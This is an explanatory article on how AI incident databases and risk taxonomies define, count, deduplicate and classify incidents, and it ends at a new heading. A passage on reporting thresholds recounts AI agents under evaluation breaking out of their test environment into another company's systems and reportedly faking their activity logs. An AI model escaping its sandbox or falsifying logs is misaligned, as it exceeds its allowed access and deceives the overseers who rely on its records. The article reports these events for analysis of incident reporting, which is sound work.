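# How AI incident databases and risk taxonomies should be structured

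## What AI incident databases and risk taxonomies are

An AI incident database is a collection of records of events in which an AI system played a part in harm or, under some definitions, near harm. An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for the harms that AI systems could cause, including harms that have not yet happened. The two are easy to confuse because terms such as fraud, privacy and discrimination appear in both.

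An AI incident is a particular event, while an AI risk is a category that does not depend on any event. In Australia, for example, an AI tool that transcribes medical appointments put into a patient's record the false claim that she took illegal drugs. This incident appeared in September 2026 as number 1695 on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. The corresponding risk is "False or misleading information", one of 24 subdomains on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page. That page is the home of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from published frameworks.

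Hazards lie between the two. A hazard is a situation in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, lists hazards next to incidents in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). One entry for November 2026 is a warning from the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose around 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The entry has a date and a country, like an incident, but the harm is still a forecast.

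Here, a report is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing. A record is one entry in a database, and it may draw on many reports. In 2020, for example, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had a single record for the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, with 18 reports attached. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a report as evidence and the record as the database's own short account of the event. A schema is the set of fields in every record and the values each field may take.

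### Why people keep both

The oldest reason for recording incidents is to stop them from happening again. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) took as its model commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor credited much of the industry's safety to its archiving and analysis of accidents and near-accidents. With a similar archive for AI, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". But aviation records rest on flight logs and expert investigations, whereas AIID and AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection, draw mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes. Engineers will therefore often learn from them what went wrong but not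 why.

A list of past events also cannot include anything that has not happened yet, but a risk taxonomy can. A company auditing a new product can go through the taxonomy's categories to check for kinds of harm it has overlooked, then use an incident database to see how those harms have come about elsewhere.

Policymakers use incident databases and risk taxonomies to set priorities. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD expects incident evidence to inform risk assessments by documenting the characteristics of systems that have already caused incidents. It also acknowledges that incidents reported in the media are probably only a small subset of the total. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts the entries in AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Those shares measure press attention, so a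 ministry that read them as shares of harm could easily misdirect its effort.

A more recent reason is legal. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting. Under such laws, categories have to come before records, because companies can't be required to report "serious" incidents until someone defines the term.

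### From a spreadsheet to several databases

Sean McGregor, the founder of AIID, started work on it in late 2018. His slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), describe the starting point as "a humble spreadsheet" and explain why its entries were called "incidents". "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" left out intended harms, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not describe events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

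Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall, who worked in technology, legal practice and reputation management respectively, were also keeping lists at the time, using Google Docs and GitHub. Pownall's list grew into AIAAIC. McGregor complained that with such lists, anyone interested in a particular technology had to page through links, and that each list reflected one person's view. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, sponsored a shared database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, the database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. A new organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over and reached full staffing in 2022.

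AIID was modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) as well as on aviation. CVE gives every publicly known software flaw a number, and in 2020 it listed 141,076 flaws. The numbers let security advisories, scoring systems and research papers from unconnected organisations refer to the same flaw. AIID copied this arrangement by numbering each incident, recording plain facts such as dates and sources, and leaving interpretation to anyone who wanted to add a taxonomy. It left interpretation to others partly because the Partnership's members disagreed too much to adopt one official set of categories. The first taxonomy followed in July 2021.

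The CVE model may not fit AI well, and some of the doubt comes from AIID itself. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, point out that a flaw in code exists even when nobody is using the program. A hiring model that reproduces the bias in its training data has no such flaw "at rest"; it does harm once an employer applies it to a purpose it cannot serve. Newer projects use the analogy anyway. The Agent Incident Registry's *About* (2026) page describes the registry as "CVE for agent incidents", where agents are AI systems that act through tools such as browsers and code editors. The analogy suits the registry's security flaws better than the 92 of its 487 records in which no attacker triggered the failure.

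### The main collections

AIM works on a different scale from the hand-edited databases because it selects entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the commercial service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then identify which groups describe an incident or a hazard, and write the summaries and labels. By contrast, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) admits a record only if it has a retrieved source and a sentence quoted from that source. The figure for AIID's size comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), which took it from the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

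| Collection | What one entry is | Where entries come from | Who labels them | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | One event of harm or near harm, with its reports attached | Public reports that anyone may submit and editors review | Editors fill in the core fields; people and machines add optional taxonomies | 1,366 incidents (March 2026); 6,173 reports (May 2026) |
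| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | One incident or hazard, built from a cluster of news articles | Event Registry's news feed | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | One incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public sources, mainly news and trade media | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | One risk described in a published framework | 74 existing frameworks | The project's researchers | More than 1,700 risks (website, undated) |
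| Agent Incident Registry | One disclosed event, attack campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | 17 source channels, including other incident databases, security advisories and legal records | A curator with a rule engine; a second person checked every record | 487 records (5 September 2026) |

The last column does not rank the collections, because an entry in the MIT repository is a possible danger that some author described, and two frameworks that describe the same danger can each add an entry. AIID's newest incident in September 2026 was number 1697, but the database has fewer live records than that because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. The table omits the MIT AI Incident Tracker because it classifies incidents that AIID has already gathered and collects none itself, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page explains.

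### Shelves and filters

After deciding what to collect, a designer must decide how to arrange it. One way is to give each item a single place, as a library does with books. Its sections sit within larger sections, so a history of Italian cooking has to stand either with the cookbooks or with the histories of Italy. Another way is to let people search by several attributes in any order, as an online shoe shop does with size, colour and price, so that the same pair turns up under all three.

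A hierarchical taxonomy places each category under one broader category, as in a tree. A faceted classification describes each record on several independent dimensions, called facets. Each facet has its own list of values, and a record receives one or more values on each facet.

An AIM entry from November 2026 concerns a man whom a British court convicted after he used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. In the MIT repository's tree of domains, the case would go under "Malicious Actors", in the subcategory "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". AIM describes it in separate fields: industry (finance), affected party (business), harm (economic), and the AI system's task (content generation). Readers can use these fields to find every case of harm to businesses, while the tree spreads those cases over many branches. The tree gives newcomers an overview on one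 page, and its counts add up to the total if each record has only one place in it.

AIM's entry on the forger also shows two features common in such systems. It has two values in the AI principles field, which is multi-label, meaning a record can have more than one value there. Its business function is "Other", a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else.

The two arrangements can be combined, since the values of a single facet may themselves form a tree, but a designer still has to choose which one is primary. For AI incidents and risks, that choice may depend on how fast AI changes. Agents, for example, have become common within a few years. Kumar and colleagues found that the documented core schemas of AIID, AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker did not consistently require the facts needed to compare agent failures, such as which tools the agent could use. Adding a category is easier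 than relabeling the old records (reclassification), but without relabeling, the old and new records are no longer comparable.

### What a schema has to do

No arrangement is good in the abstract, because people come to these collections for different purposes.

Many people want to find cases like their own. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested this by looking for incidents that affected workers. AIID had no filter for them, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it then held, searched the attached news reports for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the results. Well over a hundred incidents matched, of which 57 concerned labour. Every incident that matched "scheduling" was relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. AIM had a value for workers as an affected group, which returned 600 incidents for the United States. But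 that value covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and people who build AI systems, so it did not isolate the relevant incidents either.

Kornilova and colleagues describe a method that avoids fixed categories. A language model writes a short statement of what each system in an incident was meant to do, and software compares it with a similar statement about a company's planned product. The method can connect cases that involve entirely different models, but because similarity is a matter of degree, it doesn't produce fixed classes of incidents to count from year to year.

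Counting incidents requires every record to have the same fields, filled in the same way. Krawczyk and colleagues report that AIID's core fields are present in nearly all records but its optional taxonomies are filled in inconsistently, so a tally by harm type would partly reflect which records had been labelled. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, reporting on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AIM's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. Neither database's figures come with a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur. McGregor's slides give the example of autonomous cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road.

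A legal duty needs something simpler than either, a threshold for when a company must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. A detailed form can undermine the duty because, as McGregor explains in the June 2026 post, a company may have to give its written account of harm to opponents in a lawsuit, and an honest account of causes is as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as to an engineer. Companies may therefore be most reluctant to fill in the fields that help prevention.

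Comparing databases requires stable identifiers and a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. The Agent Incident Registry keeps a crosswalk to a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. But databases can also differ in what they count as a single event. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels and found 602 candidate records, including 115 duplicates that a crosswalk between categories would not have caught.

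## What counts as one incident

Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 500 people and three of them fall ill. A database that records each harmed person would have three entries, one that records each faulty system would have one, and a legal register limited to deaths would have none. Even if these databases used identical categories, all their totals could differ, because categories only sort the records that exist. A designer therefore has to settle the unit (what one record stands for) and the entry rule (which events get a record) before choosing between a tree and facets.

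### From report to incident to variant

Every entry in the AIID starts with a report, and Atherton and McGregor ask editors to run four checks on it. The editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, which is known in law as a "but-for" test. The report must describe actual harm or a chain of events that nearly produced it. Finally, the editor searches the existing records and, if the event already has one, adds the report to it. A second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response does not by itself create a new incident.

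An AI system can pass the but-for test without being the only or main cause of the harm. But an AI company's involvement isn't enough to pass, and neither is collecting data to train a model.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not count. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but it usually does not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is normally excluded too. This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked, but editors have to know what stopped the harm, and a news story may not include that detail.

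Many worrying reports describe no event. At first, the AIID's editors could only accept such reports as incidents or reject them, and by 2022 a backlog had built up. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, none of which described a known misidentification of a Palestinian. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment, but the but-for test would then have been hard to apply, since the soldiers at the checkpoint might have imposed similar harms without the software.

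Their solution was a second tier for "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. They took the idea from computer security, which distinguishes a known flaw in a program from an actual leak of data. A lower tier could also help if governments start to punish companies for hiding incidents, because a company could disclose first and argue about the label later. An issue is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, planned to align the two terms, but the October 2026 edition of the editors' guide still uses "issue".

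If the checkpoint software did misidentify people, and someone reported every case, editors could not research each one by hand. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. The current guide requires only "substantially similar" causes. McGregor and colleagues also extended the identifier to three parts, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT.VARIANT, where the namespace identifies the organisation that issued the number. A national database could then number its own incidents without its identifiers clashing with the AIID's.

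In practice, the boundaries still depend on editors' judgement. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added from May to July 2026. The AIID gave one number to Waymo robotaxis entering closed motorway construction zones in Arizona and California, and one to the bans that Discord's automated moderation wrongly imposed on more than 8,000 users. It gave separate numbers to two scams in Florida in which fraudsters sent owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and asked for vet's fees. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since Discord's bans came from one system and the dog owners were different victims in different towns, but one incident number may then stand for a single couple's loss or for thousands of people's.

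The guide now also allows separate records for a campaign and the events within it if both are useful. This suits a long disinformation operation, where a reader may want the whole story or a single fake video. It also means the same harm can appear in the database twice.

### How AIM builds an entry

AIM reaches its unit from the other direction. It starts with Event Registry's clusters of news articles. The OECD describes the steps that AIM has used since November 2024:

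1. The system retrieves clusters that carry AI-related tags, such as "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify every article in the cluster separately. The most common label wins, so if two of three articles describe a hazard, a cluster that started as an incident becomes a hazard.
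4. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles, which the system picks from different outlets according to each outlet's ranking in its country.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

About 1,000 clusters a day go through this process. The OECD gives two figures for how many are classified as incidents or hazards, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

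AIM treats roughly one burst of news coverage as one incident. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably be treated as a separate event. A lawsuit a year after an accident could therefore produce a second entry, whereas the AIID's rule would attach it to the first. The majority vote also makes the label depend partly on how journalists wrote about the event. AIM generates its summary when it adds the entry, so the summary may not include facts that emerge later.

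Two AIM entries show how much the approaches can differ. When a privacy authority fined Character.AI, a chatbot company, for failing to protect minors and breaking data protection law, the OECD monitor labelled the fine an incident because it confirmed a violation. An AIID editor would first look for the underlying harm and treat the fine as a response to it. In another entry, the OECD monitor labelled the removal of rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons a hazard, although in the event described no weapon had harmed anyone and the AI system had not done anything new. The AIID's guide would count this as an issue at most.

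AIM has a label, "complementary information", for updates to past incidents, so it can keep follow-up stories separate from new incidents. How reliably it does so depends on a model correctly identifying those stories as follow-ups.

### Five definitions side by side

Some of these differences come from method and others from wording. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definitions, which AIM applies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the definitions in other databases and laws. The table condenses five definitions.

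| Definition | What has to happen | Does unrealised harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "AI incident" | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Near harm does; other potential harm is an issue |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | No; near misses and other potential harms are hazards |
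| AIAAIC, "AI incident" | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Yes, if it "potentially causes harm" |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Only under the deception clause |

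The wording of these definitions affects what counts as an incident. Because its definition includes the word "alleged", the AIID can record an accusation without ruling on it. AIAAIC's definition includes the word "sudden", which fits a crash better than a slow injustice, although its repository also includes controversies. The OECD includes harm from the development of AI, so training a model on copyrighted books could be an incident before anyone has used the model. Perset and Aranda also read the OECD's categories broadly, placing psychological harm under health, misinformation under rights, and financial loss under property.

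The databases can work without a precise definition of an incident because they can adjust their rules as they go. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports by a "growing rule set" instead of a fixed definition. Laws have less room to do this because companies need to know in advance what they must report and how quickly. This helps explain why both laws in the table define a narrow class of severe events and why, as Sidhu and colleagues note, neither defines "incident" in general.

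### A near miss and a break-in

The AIID's guide describes a case in which a fraudster clones a voice and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer the money. The AIID counts this as an incident because someone outside the system prevented the loss. It is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. AIAAIC's wording would probably include it if the story became public. Neither the EU's nor California's definition would cover it, because nobody suffered serious harm and no advanced model deceived its developer.

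Because the AIID and the OECD define "AI incident" differently, a researcher who merges their incident lists will mix the AIID's near misses with the OECD's realised harms. To avoid this, the researcher would first have to find the near misses in the AIID and reclassify them as hazards.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This seems to count as an incident under the AIID's, the OECD's and AIAAIC's definitions, because AI agents carried out a real intrusion on an outside company.

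In California, by contrast, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law, SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had gone through the law's categories in July and found the official's conclusion plausible. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur, such as bodily injury, or damage above a billion dollars. The fourth, the deception clause, applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against their developer to get around its controls, they did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the event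 shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might meet the condition on deception, though public accounts did not then show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Mission Local has since reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they met it. The condition on testing was arguably met, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking ability, not deception. The condition on catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and cost little money.

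Their larger objection is that a company has to know whether a model was deceptive, and how far the event raises the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. Often only an investigation could establish either, and reports are meant to make investigations possible. They propose a low bar for short, simple reports and a higher one for detailed disclosures. This division is sensible because reporting an event that turns out to be minor would then take little work. A single definition of "critical safety incident" cannot set both thresholds, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

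OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. This does not establish that the break-in was a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because a company may notify out of caution. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has asked for part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would closely fit the Hugging Face case but would be less useful for other kinds of incident.

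### One scandal or thousands of incidents?

A clear definition of an incident does not settle where one begins and ends. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families faced severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AIID records all of this as a single incident, number 101.

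Paeth and colleagues discuss the case in their review of more than 750 AIID incidents, which identifies four recurring problems for editors. One is that an incident's start and end can be unclear. In this case, it is hard to say when the faulty algorithm entered the decision process or when the harm ended for a child who had spent years away from home. Some events have not ended. The AIID has one number for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for whole Russian disinformation operations that keep changing.

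Another problem is multiplicity, where one system harms many people in much the same way. A translation program can repeat the same gender bias for any number of users, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it rarely makes mistakes. Sometimes editors cannot separate the cases. One AIID record covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, and Paeth and colleagues observe that such investigations often group accidents without the details needed to tell them apart.

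There are good reasons to give each family in the Dutch case its own record. Each had its own accusation, debts and dates, a family seeking redress needs its own case on file, and separate records make it easier to count the people harmed. But public sources seldom describe every family, so most of the records would be nearly empty. A more serious objection is that discrimination becomes visible only when cases are compared. Someone reading the records one at a time would see what looked like unrelated mistakes, and would need the whole set to notice who was making them and which families were affected.

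Variants could accommodate both views. Incident 101 would remain the record of the scandal, and AIID:101.1, AIID:101.2 and so on could each stand for one family. But variants must involve substantially similar harms, so an editor would have to decide whether a family that repaid some money belongs under the same heading as a family that lost its children. Still, a parent record with linked cases loses less information than either extreme, provided that the software shows which level a user is counting.

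The OECD's definition is compatible with a single record because it covers a "series of events". Perset and Aranda chose the phrase partly so that an accumulation of small incidents could count as a serious one. The scandal would probably count as serious under the EU's definition because it breached fundamental rights, but the definition does not specify whether an authority should expect one notification or one per family. Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's unsolved problems.

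The third problem Paeth and colleagues describe is harm to society at large. The Dutch scandal brought down a government, but it also harmed identifiable people. Other cases may have no identifiable victim. The AIID has a record of YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showing more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether watching them harmed any one viewer, and the case for counting this as an incident rests on the damage to public debate. The AIID accepts such records, though its editors find them the hardest to compare with others.

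Finally, some facts cannot be known. An editor working from news reports will often not learn which model a company used or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues stress that the company may not know either. Its logs may be incomplete or lost, and customers may have altered the system. The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. In the Dutch case, both officials and software took part in the decisions, so how much of the harm the algorithm caused is a matter of judgement.

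A legal duty to report would therefore narrow the gaps without closing them, and a schema should allow for those that remain. A date field, for instance, needs to accept a range, an open end or "unknown", because editors will invent a date if the field requires a single day. One of the AIID's optional taxonomies already marks each cause as "known" or "potential".

### Finding duplicates

Whatever unit a database counts, someone has to notice when two reports describe the same event. AIID editors do this by searching for names, places, systems and distinctive phrases, but differences in wording can mislead them. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent one morning in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one headline about the accident gave the number of workers treated (54) and another gave the number sent to hospital (24).

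Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could do the matching. They took 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the AIID. A language model turned the title and text of each report into a list of numbers, called a vector, and did the same for each incident. The software then compared the two vectors, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

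similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts are about similar things. For each new report, the software ranked all incidents by this score.

The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time. Using only titles, it reached 77.2%, and an older method that matches words instead of meaning reached 58.4%. When the researchers added training data in the order the reports had arrived, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, with a dip to 88.3% along the way.

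These are good results for a tool that gives an editor a shortlist, but they do not show that software could take over the decision. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the test did not measure whether the software could recognise a new incident, the judgement that determines whether a duplicate is created. The 475 test reports were also one eighth of all reports, so the training data probably included other articles about the same events. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the method in the AIID's daily work.

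Very similar reports can describe different incidents. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from a different company, Coco, crashed into another Chicago bus shelter. The AIID rightly lists them as separate incidents. Companies, dates and exact places distinguish such cases better than general resemblance, so a matching tool ought to check those fields too. Human review remains useful for the same reason. AIM uses a language model to decide whether reports describe the same incident, and the OECD's description of the method gives no error rate for that step.

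Combining databases multiplies duplicates. A company in Düsseldorf runs the register ai-incidents.eu, which opened with 25,824 entries from seven collections. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported that the collections include the OECD's monitor, the AIID, MITRE ATLAS (a database of attacks on AI systems), and a list of court cases with AI-invented material. Heute also cautioned that several entries may describe the same event.

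The register can count one event several times. If a judge sanctions a lawyer for citing cases that a chatbot made up, the AIID and the list of court cases may each record it, and AIM may record it twice, once when the story breaks and again when an appeal brings new coverage a month later. The register would then have four entries for one event. Its total can also be lower than the number of events, because the AIID's single record of the Discord bans covers more than 8,000 of them.

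## Hierarchical taxonomies

A hierarchical taxonomy arranges categories in a tree and assigns each record to a branch. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy has a "Privacy & Security" domain with two subdomains, one for leaks of sensitive information and one for attacks on AI systems. A record of a chatbot revealing a patient's address belongs under leaks, so it also counts towards the whole domain.

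### How a tree works

The one broader category above each category is its parent. Categories with the same parent are siblings, and siblings have to meet two conditions. They must not overlap, so that no item fits two of them, and together they must cover everything that belongs to the parent, so that every item has a place. If both conditions hold, the counts add up:

items in the parent = items in child 1 + items in child 2 + … + items in the last child

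The same sum works at every level. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) presents a four-level taxonomy of the risks that governments and AI companies name in their policies. The lowest level consists of 314 specific risks, and the number of categories in each branch adds up to the total:

| Top-level branch | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
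| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

A newcomer can learn the four top-level categories in a minute and then open only the branch they need, instead of memorising all 314 risks. A regulator can report a total for all societal risks and a specialist a total for one kind of fraud, and the two figures will be consistent.

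If sibling categories overlap, the labeller has to choose one or enter the item twice, and double entry makes the children add up to more than the parent. If siblings leave a gap, items that fall into it go under "other" or drop out. An "other" category makes any set of siblings complete, but readers learn very little from a large total under "other".

### How the MIT team built its tree

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) started from other people's published classifications. In April 2024 they searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers. These searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 articles. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising articles next. They stopped when the software no longer showed them relevant articles, leaving 9,343 unread.

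Of the 91 articles the team read in full or received from experts, 43 qualified. The keyword search found 21 of these, following citations led to 13 more, and experts suggested 9, so the search alone would have missed about half. By March 2025 the team had added another 22 documents. The 65 documents contained 1,612 risks, which it copied in their original wording.

To sort them, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers pick the existing framework that suits their purpose best, sort their material into it, and change the framework only where something does not fit. The MIT team picked a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. They then revised it in three rounds:

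1. One researcher sorted 100 risks. The commonest misfits concerned AI systems that fail or that attackers can break into. The team added a seventh area for technical failures and new subcategories for security, governance failure and competition between developers.
2. Another 100 risks showed that some of the wording applied only to language models, so the team broadened it. They also added a subcategory for the welfare of AI systems.
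3. The researcher sorted the remaining 577 risks then in the database. The team split one subcategory in two, separating AI systems that pursue goals of their own from AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

The subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, came later.

Autonomous weapons show how much judgement this involved. After the first round, they had their own subcategory under technical failures. In the final version, they are grouped with weapons development under misuse, because the team mostly saw the risk as the result of human decisions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that such weapons can also fail like any other AI system, but the taxonomy has only one place for them.

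Starting from an existing framework saves time, but the new taxonomy inherits some of its categories. "Human-computer interaction" is a top-level domain in the MIT tree partly because it was one of Weidinger's six areas. A team that had started from a taxonomy of industrial robots might have chosen different top-level domains.

On average, the source documents mentioned 8 of the finished tree's 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents and AI welfare in 3%. A company using a single published framework as its checklist would therefore typically miss two thirds of the subdomains, which is a good argument for a merged tree.

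The size of the gap depends on the level of detail, though. The average document covered 66% of the seven domains, and several covered all seven. Some papers were also not meant to be complete, such as a survey on making AI systems pursue their designers' goals.

The team could place 1,409 of the 1,612 risks (87%) in the taxonomy. Some source documents described their risks too vaguely to sort. Other risks received a domain but no subdomain, so subdomain totals do not always add up to the domain total.

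### Trees from incidents and policies

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides nine types of harm, such as physical, psychological and reputational, into 69 specific harms. The categories are meant for the general public to use. More than 25 volunteers developed them from earlier taxonomies, human-rights charters and the 1,500 or more incidents and issues then in the AIAAIC repository.

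Between February and April 2024, members of the group tested the categories on 39 incidents, producing over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds, and revised definitions where people had labelled the same incident differently. No one outside the group took part, so the tests do not show whether outsiders would find the categories clear.

The volunteers left causes out of the taxonomy so that it would not depend on any particular technology. They expected to add new categories mostly at the lower level, because a new product may cause a new specific harm but rarely a new type of harm.

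*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* instead built its taxonomy upwards from the specific risks in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read the policies line by line, without language models, which might have invented content. For example, OpenAI's rules prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google's prohibited the unlicensed practice of a profession. The researchers put both under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational misuses", which is part of "system and operational risks".

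When the researchers compared companies, how much the policies appeared to agree depended on the level of the taxonomy. Every company's policies mentioned harassment, a level-3 category, but no company named more than six of the 11 kinds of harassment at level 4, which include threats, trolling and publishing someone's private details. No company policy mentioned "disempowering workers", although the White House's 2023 executive order on AI covered it.

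A company that covers more of the tree is not necessarily more responsible, since some branches come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power", which the researchers regard as censorship. Besides comparing policies, the tree can be used to organise safety tests for AI models, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) arranges its tests by the tree's four levels.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. It largely keeps the top-level categories of general taxonomies but adds lower-level types that those taxonomies could not accommodate without losing information, chiefly sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. This result fits what Abercrombie and colleagues had expected. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of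 the total.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Categories | Places for one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT domains) | Risks in published frameworks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | One |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harms in incidents | 9 types, 69 specific harms | As many as apply |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | Risks that policies name | 4, 16, 45 and 314 on four levels | One |
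| Jiao and colleagues | Harms in child-related incidents | 11 categories of harm to individuals and 11 of harm to society, each with subtypes | One of each |

### An event with two harms

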